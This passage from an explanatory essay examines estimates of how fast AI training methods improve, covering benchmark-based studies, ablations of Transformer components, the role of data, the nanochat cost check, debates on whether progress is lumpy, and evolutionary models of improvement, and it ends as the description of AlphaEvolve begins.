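Prediction error on old text collections says little about what recent models can do, so later studies use benchmarks or the time horizon. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each model, by the method that also underlies the ECI. They then assumed that

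C = k ln F + b

where C is ability, F is training compute, k is what a given increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used families of models that one company had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within such a family b is constant, so any difference in ability comes from compute. With k known, they could calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose.

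Three Meta model families had enough data, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is the divisor in an exponent, a small change in k changes this estimate greatly. LLaMA 2 alone has a k of 0.20 and gives a factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and gives about 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Using the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

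Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked backwards from METR's time horizon. In their model,

growth of methods = (growth of horizon / γ) − growth of training compute

where each growth rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly factor, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated γ at about 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Their result for the growth of methods was 1.265, a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37.

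In a rough version of the calculation, the horizon doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025, a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing that by γ, which is 0.454, gives 2.62. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it accounts for 1.50 of this, which leaves 1.12 for methods, or a factor of about 3 a year. Using METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 instead gives a factor of nearly 16. The choice of years changes the answer about as much as the choice of method does. The higher figure also includes any gains from reasoning training, although both model families used to estimate γ predate its widespread use.

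Two estimates from 2026 differ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts progress at a factor of 2.23 a year for models trained with about 10²³ operations, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. That figure leaves out post-training, which is all the training after the text-prediction stage. The newsletter's author, who also worked on the 2024 study, tried to include it and estimated a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that his guess might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year.

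| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up, judged from several studies | 20 | 2 to 200 |
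| Epoch AI's newsletter (2026) | Author's judgement, with post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, both models took the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a test with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The whole difference must therefore come from better methods and data.

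To convert the difference in scores into a saving in compute, Epoch used the other GPT models that don't reason before answering. Their scores rise with training compute, so a line through them shows roughly how much compute the older approach would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Epoch estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over a little more than five years, these rates compound to a total saving of about 40-fold to 4,000-fold.

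The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI's methods improved from one GPT model to the next, so some of the gains the line attributes to compute came from better methods, which pushes the estimate down. Two other factors could push it up. gpt-oss-20b may have learned from the output of a larger model whose training compute isn't counted, and it can use far more computation on each answer than GPT-3 did.

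### Why the intervals are so wide

The main problem with these estimates is a shortage of data. Researchers can use a model only if they know its release date, ability and training compute, and companies often keep the training compute secret. When each trend line is based on a handful of models, one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

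Companies also tend to adopt better methods and larger training runs at the same time. If every new model has both, it is hard to determine from a statistical fit which one lowered the error. This is why the model families in the newer studies matter so much, even though there are few of them.

Post-training is largely missing from the data. Ho and colleagues (2024) deliberately excluded it. Later studies use benchmark scores that include its benefits, but almost no company publishes how much compute it uses for post-training. According to Epoch AI, earlier work found that single post-training methods usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10 times the compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. These are one-off gains, and public data don't show how often they occur.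 Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress are too low if they leave these gains out, and can be too high if they count the benefits but not the compute used for post-training.

Tuning to benchmarks pushes the estimates up too. A developer can train a small model on material that resembles a popular test, so that its score rises more than its usefulness. Developers have had more opportunity to do this with recent models, because many of the tests didn't exist when older ones were trained. Epoch's newsletter would lower its estimate only slightly for this, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

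### Whitfill's objection

The equation in Ho and colleagues (2024) treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimated rate of progress. Suppose that companies with better methods train on less text because they can beat their rivals without a huge dataset. The models trained on the most text will then tend to have worse methods, so extra text will appear to help less than it really does. This makes the estimate of β too low, so the estimated yearly rate of progress for data, h/β, is too high.

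The fit can also underestimate progress. A company with excellent engineers may have both the best methods and the most text, and the fit then attributes gains from the methods to the text. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between good methods and large datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

His evidence that the published rate is too high comes from experiments that hold the methods fixed and vary only the amount of data. These give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the whole gap is bias, progress is about nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. Applying that factor to their overall result would mean that the computing power needed halves about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of only 12% a year.

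But a bias that large would require a strange pattern. By Whitfill's formula, a model trained on ten times as much text as another of the same date would on average have methods so much worse that the extra text would help only as much as a 1.3-fold increase. The missing floor, E, better explains part of the gap. Without it, the equation counts error that no method could remove as removable, so any improvement looks smaller in percentage terms. This lowers β and h together and leaves their ratio nearly unchanged. Ho and colleagues found that including E made little difference to their doubling times, and Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ for many reasons.

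The 2025 studies that estimate the effect of compute within model families avoid this error, because the methods are the same throughout a family. Their central estimates are still factors of 3.5 and 6. Unequal skill can distort these estimates in other ways, as Grok 3 did to Scher's, but the results make a rate as low as 12% a year unlikely.

### The exponential is an assumption

None of these studies shows that algorithmic progress is exponential. Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed a constant yearly rate in their equation. The others either fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale or take an average growth rate over the period. Each method would give a yearly rate even if progress had come in two large jumps with nothing between them. A good fit is also weak evidence of exponential progress, because most of the variation in the data comes from differences in model size.

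Ho and colleagues (2024) ran one test of whether the rate of progress had changed. They let the rate differ before and after a cut-off year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cut-off every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. They warn that a moderate change could easily go undetected in their data.

The factors in the table rise from 1.7 for image recognition in the 2010s to 10 or 20 now. Some of this apparent acceleration may be real, since reasoning models brought new gains after 2024. But the later estimates also measure different things: language instead of images, benchmark scores instead of prediction error, and, in Scher's case, catch-up. Testing for super-exponential progress would require applying one method to one kind of ability over the whole period.

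The equations also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt this. Its experiments and literature survey account for less than a 100-fold saving at small scales, over a period for which Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold saving.

### Multiplying methods by computing power

Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the training compute of leading models grows 4- to 5-fold a year. With 4.5 as the middle value, the growth of effective compute depends mostly on which rate of algorithmic progress one believes:

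| Yearly factor from methods | Yearly growth of effective compute | Doubling time | Doubling time if training compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3.8 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 13.5 | 3.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 45 | 2.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 50 | 225 | 1.5 months | 2.1 months |

On a logarithmic scale, computing power contributes more than half of the growth if methods improve 3-fold a year, but methods contribute about 60% if they improve 10-fold. The disagreement about this rate therefore matters most for predicting what would happen if companies could no longer increase their computing power.

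Small differences in the rate of improvement also become large over time. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2014 and 2023 better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold, for a combined increase of 22 billion-fold. The 22,000-fold figure draws on several versions of their equation and implies a doubling every 7.5 months, whereas doubling every 8.4 months for nine years gives only about 7,400-fold. They also note that no model in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

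AI ability, as measured by time horizon, grows more slowly than effective compute. With Whitfill and colleagues' value for γ, a 13.5-fold yearly increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon 3.3-fold a year, so it doubles every seven months. With a 45-fold yearly increase, it doubles in a little under five months.

The growth of training compute may not last. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) attributes part of a 4.5-fold trend to longer training runs and describes further lengthening as unlikely. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. If that third disappeared and nothing replaced it, 4.5-fold growth would fall to about 2.7-fold. Individual models already depart from the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because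 OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Slower growth in computing power could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power is the main limit on algorithmic progress, so in their model halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028, they expect AI to reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033. If the trend continued unchanged, AI would reach it in 2029.

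## Whether a few inventions or many small changes produced the gains

If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold every year, a model from late 2024 should be about a million times as efficient as one from early 2019. Anson Ho, who proposed that rate in Epoch AI's newsletter, applies it to OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and finds the result hard to believe. Both are Transformers, and they differ mainly by a handful of refinements. Either much of the gain came from something other than algorithms, or a few inventions produced very large gains.

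*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines whether training methods improve smoothly, through many small changes, or in rare large steps. The researchers have since revised its figures, but some commentators still quote the old ones.

### Swapping out one component at a time

An ablation removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. They calculated each newer component's compute-equivalent gain by comparing how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

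| Newer component | What it does | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Sets how far each training step moves each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks where each word stands in the text | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
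| SwiGLU | Transforms the signal inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes saves less than half of the compute, and multiplying their gains exaggerates the total. The team also built a "Retro Transformer" with four older components at once. Based on the separate ablations, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured difference was only 1.33 times. For the modern Transformer compared with an LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, while the measured gain was 7.9 times.

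Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components work best with others of their own generation. An old component may do worse in a modern design than in its original one, so an ablation measures the mismatch as well as the component's own weakness. The size of the overlap is uncertain. When the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the two measured gains were 2.7 and 5.9, both still well below the products.

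### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

Some methods save a larger share of the work on bigger jobs. Sorting a list by comparing every item with every other takes about n² steps, while merge sort takes about n × log₂ n. Merge sort is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million, with no change to the method.

To see whether anything similar happens in language models, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, all below 30 million parameters. They fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute C:

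error above the floor = A / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the remaining error in a modern Transformer but only 14% in an LSTM. Most of the increase in the exponent came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and the refinements made since 2017 added little.

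The Transformer's advantage therefore depends on how good a model one wants. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to get within 3.4 units of the error floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 units.

The two values of α show how quickly this gap widens. An LSTM matches a Transformer trained with compute C when its own compute, C_L, satisfies

A_L / C_L^0.067 = A_T / C^0.093

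Solving for C_L shows that it grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, so the Transformer's gain, C_L / C, grows as C^0.39. In general, the gain is k × C^γ, where k is a constant and γ is the ratio of the two exponents minus one.

Now suppose that nobody invents anything further and developers simply spend more. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so after t years

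gain = k × (C₀ × 4.1^t)^γ = (gain at the start) × (4.1^γ)^t

When γ is 0.4, 4.1^γ is 1.76, so the methods appear to improve exponentially, by a constant 76% a year, when measured against the LSTM. But all the improvement after the first year comes from larger budgets. The paper projects a slightly lower rate of 63% a year.

The same models show no progress when measured against a different baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. They assume this design improves on an ordinary Transformer by a constant factor of 2, so the gain's growth rate is zero. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the analyst names the older method used for comparison. The 63% rate would also fall to zero if training compute stopped growing.

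### Correcting a mistake about model size

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Later work traced the error in the OpenAI formula to very small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and an unsuitable training schedule.

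This gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla rule is correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. By their formula, the Kaplan rule needs about 1.2 times as much compute at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² (their figure for a notable model in 2023), and about 18 times as much at 10²⁴. The actual saving is less certain because, for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developers followed.

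Putting everything together at 2023 compute gives

352 (LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

after allowing for rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction for 16%. Together they make up 88%. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 is the estimated gain from the mixture of experts, which the team took from earlier studies.

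The total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. Better data, innovations that the team didn't test, or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference. Models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations would have gained about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, gives in a decade.

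### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest training runs in the study used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures come from extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. At that range, a small error in slope produces a very large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at the results for 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still supplied most of the gain in every case. The conclusion that progress was concentrated is therefore much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

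The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer design and left out later variants. Engineers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has studied how best to enlarge an LSTM. The team admits that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, which isn't enough to rule this out.

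One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum analysis that relies on the paper, objected that more than a dozen innovations were missing from the ablations, and estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gave a gain of about a factor of 2 on its own. One of the paper's authors replied that most such innovations came after mid-2023, where the study ends. Another reader doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would attribute gains from larger training compute to better algorithms. Their data include models of different dates with similar training compute, and if the later ones were no better, the fit should show no progress. That is right in principle but, as the reader conceded, date and compute rise together too closely for the fit to separate their effects well.

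The mixture of experts may be a third invention whose gain grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that puts its gain at 7-fold for 10²² operations and another that puts it at 20-fold for 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. If either study is right, the small changes contributed even less than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

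An invention of this kind can look unimpressive at first, and the size of the gain depends partly on when researchers make it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold in the smallest-scale comparison and, by extrapolation, about 77-fold at the training compute of 2017. Forethought argues that larger budgets also make such inventions easier to find, since even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

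### Better data

The rival explanation is that most "algorithmic" progress came from better training data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions like those in benchmarks. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century.

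Companies' spending partly supports him. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have revenue of around a billion dollars, most of it apparently from the large AI companies. Specialists write questions with worked answers, and programmers build copies of popular websites for models to practise on. If this work produced most of the gains, progress consisted of very many small additions.

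Synthetic data can also save compute in one large step. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a model distilled from the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance, and training it took only 3% as much compute as training BERT. The saving looks so large partly because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

Millidge based his argument on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained every recipe on every collection and scored the resulting models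 on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. But models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse on these tests than models trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions.

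Patel and Han describe the two sources of gain as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint gain they report, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Even if the effects on scores add up, the compute savings don't necessarily multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall between components.

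These results are compatible with the case for a few large inventions. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment starts after the biggest change, and both studies found that later refinements to the architecture saved fairly little compute. The two studies also measure ability differently. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate is based on prediction error on fixed collections of text, which cleaner or more exam-like training data improves only slightly. Better data is therefore a weak explanation for that figure but a strong one for progress on benchmarks. It also more easily explains recent gains that, as Ho observes, came without much growth in training compute.

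Data may account for a different share of the gains in the largest models. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one has room for almost any text and may perform worse if strict filtering means training it on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale until unfiltered data works best. Patel and Han also think their method undervalues some architecture work. Many innovations make it possible to use more compute, by keeping training stable or letting it run across thousands of chips, but don't reduce the compute a small model needs.

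Data and algorithms can be hard to separate even in principle. One forum reader gave the example of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The problems were of little use for training until researchers had a method that could learn from them, and the method doesn't work without the problems, so it makes no sense to ask which produced more of the gain.

### Doubts about exponential efficiency, and the nanochat check

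In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts that language models have improved enormously but doubts that their training efficiency rises exponentially. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that improvements in the core learning method have raised that efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says that he has never trained a language model and wrote the analysis quickly.

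Byrnes puts the work of adapting software to hardware in a separate category because its possible gains are limited. No program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, and no number can take up less than one bit. One of his readers collected published figures showing that large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 used 38–43% in 2024. Engineers worked hard in those years, but mostly to keep utilisation from falling as they connected more chips.

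Byrnes therefore questions Amodei's estimate that methods improve about 4-fold a year. Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements, many of about 1.2-fold, some of about 2-fold and a very few of about 10-fold. On a logarithmic scale, one 10-fold improvement is worth about thirteen of the 1.2-fold ones, so even rare large finds could supply much of the total. Byrnes calculates that Amodei's description implies at least a 3,000-fold gain in seven years and suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, see its utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, and then restore it to 60%. An analyst who counted both the extra chips and a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency would count part of the same improvement twice. Other readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which might be higher than the average over seven years.

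As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small chat models cheaply. According to Karpathy's figures, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, for about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours on eight Nvidia chips, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

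Byrnes showed that a 600-fold saving doesn't require a dramatic improvement in algorithms. His suggested breakdown is a guess, but Patel and Han later measured two of its four factors:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess, 2019–2026 | Patel and Han's result, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | 5 | 3.7 |
| Data | 8 | 12 |
| Adapting software to hardware | 2.5 | – |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | – |

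The agreement is fairly close for a guess published seven months before the measurement. A 5-fold gain over seven years is only about 26% a year, far below the rates that most statistical studies report. But nanochat measures the cost of reaching a low, fixed level of ability, so if the gain from a method grows with compute, a test at GPT-2's level will miss most of it.

nanochat's public leaderboard shows how unequal individual improvements can be. Between January and March 2026, contributors reduced the training time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours in three steps. Using lower-precision arithmetic and a different model size saved 4%, processing more text in each training step saved 5%, and switching to another dataset saved 27%.

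### Are AI advances unusually lumpy?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would advance in 2008 and again a decade later. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls progress lumpy if it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. Lumpiness matters because a team that makes a very large advance alone could leave every competitor behind. Hanson expected AI to resemble other fields, in which most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, though he accepted that there had been exceptions, such as nuclear weapons.

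Yudkowsky's main evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than earlier versions that had learned from human games. Yudkowsky emphasised that it did this quickly and without using anything people knew about Go. He thought this undermined Hanson's expectation that machines would have to rebuild human knowledge piece by piece.

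Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence of how common large advances are, just as one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes occur. He conceded that two in a row would be stronger evidence. When Yudkowsky asked what could change his mind short of the world ending, Hanson proposed a test using citations. If AI advances are unusually lumpy, citations should be more concentrated on a few papers in AI than in other fields. Hanson expected no such difference, because citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most disciplines once each paper's citation count is divided by its field's average.

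That regularity also weakens his test. Hanson acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance. The most important paper of the year would then attract a similar share of citations whether it saved 10% of the compute or 99%. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that many small improvements can produce a sudden jump in results. Many separate improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none produced an explosion until the last was in place. Scores can jump in the same way on a benchmark that gives no credit for partial success.

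The AI researcher Paul Christiano has disagreed with Yudkowsky on similar grounds. He expects a slightly worse version of any powerful system to come first, because many groups are competing to find each improvement. In a 2018 passage that Byrnes quotes, Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could come close to the best machine learning of 2017 within three years if they had 2017's hardware, data and software tools. If so, the field's ideas are fairly easy to find once researchers have the means to use them. Yudkowsky puts more weight on rare insights that competitors miss.

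In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tested their views with a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of two. It also wasn't a sudden jump, since a DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before.

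Byrnes thinks the modest gains since the Transformer support Christiano's view that researchers soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. He makes an exception for new paradigms, and the Transformer was arguably one. If it supplied 72% of the gain in efficiency by 2023, the ideas behind language models were much lumpier than Hanson expected. But their effects were still spread out, because Google published the design for competitors to use, and most of its advantage appeared only as they all trained larger models over the following years.

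## Improvement by trial, variation and selection

Researchers can seldom calculate beforehand whether a change to an AI system will help, so they have to try it. Some programs now make and test changes with little human help, which makes the comparison with mutation almost literal. Biologists have a theory of how the gains from this kind of trial and error change over time, and they have been testing it in an experiment since 1988.

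### How an evolutionary search works

The simplest evolutionary search starts with one working program and a test that scores it. The computer copies the program, changes the copy, tests it, and keeps whichever version scores higher. It then repeats the cycle, perhaps thousands of times. Most practical systems keep a population of programs, so a version that scores poorly can still lead to a better one later.

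The rate of improvement depends on how often a change helps and by how much. Suppose one change in fifty helps, and each success makes the program 3% faster. Doubling the program's speed then takes about 1,200 trials. If these figures and the number of trials per month stay constant, its speed grows exponentially. If good changes become half as common with every doubling, each doubling takes twice as many trials as the last, and growth is linear. Exponential growth would then require an exponentially rising number of trials per month.

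Gradient descent trains a neural network through small adjustments, calculating for every parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and by how much. A small step in a random direction is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. In a model with n parameters, such a step typically changes the error by only about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, or a thousandth as much when n is a million.

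This calculation works only for quantities that can vary smoothly. A parameter can rise by a millionth, but the number of layers in a network can change only by whole numbers, and code also changes in discrete steps. AI development therefore has two loops. Gradient descent sets the parameters during training, while people choose the architecture, the data and the training method, largely by trying alternatives.

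Planned design needs fewer trials, but it requires a theory that predicts the result. Scaling laws predict the effect of changing a model's size, but developers have no such theory for most other changes.

### Fisher, Kimura and Orr on the size of steps

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how likely a random mutation is to help. In his geometric model, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits, and the best combination of traits is another point at distance d. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum. When n is large, the chance of this is approximately

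P = 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n / (2d)

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 100 traits and an optimum at distance 1, a mutation of size 0.02 helps 46% of the time, one of size 0.1 helps 31% of the time, and one of size 0.4 helps only 2% of the time. Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds mainly by very small changes.

Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that a helpful mutation must also survive. It starts in a single individual, which may die without offspring through bad luck. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s spreads through the population with a probability of only about 2s, so most small improvements vanish. If the benefit is proportional to the mutation's size r, the chance of success is proportional to r × P, where P is the probability that the mutation is helpful. This product is highest when the scaled size x is about 0.75, which corresponds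 to a size of 0.15 in the example. Mutations of sizes 0.02 and 0.4 each succeed about a quarter as often.

In 1998, H. Allen Orr extended the calculation from a single step to the whole approach to the optimum. As d shrinks, x grows, so a mutation of the same size becomes less likely to help. A mutation of size 0.1 helps 31% of the time at the start but 16% of the time once the organism has covered half the distance. Orr found that the average sizes of successive steps fall roughly as a geometric sequence, each a constant fraction of the one before, so the approach consists of a few large steps and many small ones.

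For a search with a fixed goal, the theory therefore predicts large early gains followed by smaller and smaller ones. Noise in the test can hide small gains, much as chance can eliminate slightly beneficial mutations in Kimura's argument. If a program's running time varies by 1% from run to run, a single run can't reveal a gain of 0.1%. Quadrupling the number of traits doubles x, so changes to a system with more interacting parts must be smaller to have the same chance of helping. An engineer's proposals are more likely to help than Fisher's random mutations, but engineers also run short of easy improvements.

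### Lenski's bacteria

In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh sugar solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples at regular intervals, so they can revive the ancestors and let them compete with their descendants.

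Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski analysed the first 50,000 generations in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013). They measured fitness, w, as the bacteria's growth rate relative to the ancestor's in direct competition. They compared a hyperbola that levels off at a ceiling with a power law that has no ceiling:

w = (1 + bt)^a

where t is the number of generations. The power law fitted better. Fitted only to the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones well, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement. With a at about 0.095 and b at about 0.005, fitness reaches 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.45 after 10,000 and 1.69 after 50,000. The first 2,000 generations brought a larger gain than the last 40,000. On this curve, fitness never stops rising, but a population that wanted to double its present fitness would need about 1,500 times as many generations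 as it has already had.

The three researchers attributed the slowdown to two effects. A helpful mutation adds less to bacteria that are already fit, and because these bacteria don't exchange genes, helpful mutations in different individuals compete and most disappear. Viewed closely, the early curve in one population rose in steps, one each time a new mutant took over.

One population also made a much bigger change. After about 31,000 generations it began to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The population then grew several times larger. When researchers revived older samples, those from later generations evolved the ability again more readily, so earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve.

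If AI development resembled this experiment, AI would keep improving for a very long time, but at a falling percentage rate. Exponential progress would need something the bacteria in their unchanging flasks lack, such as a growing number of trials or changes that are more likely to help.

### Programs that rewrite programs

Older evolutionary programs changed code using rules that people had written, and good rules are hard to design. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, used a language model to write the changes instead, improving one short function at a time. In a geometric puzzle called the cap set problem, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, while the largest previously known set had 496.

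Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which can change whole files of code. AlphaEvolve repeats five steps:

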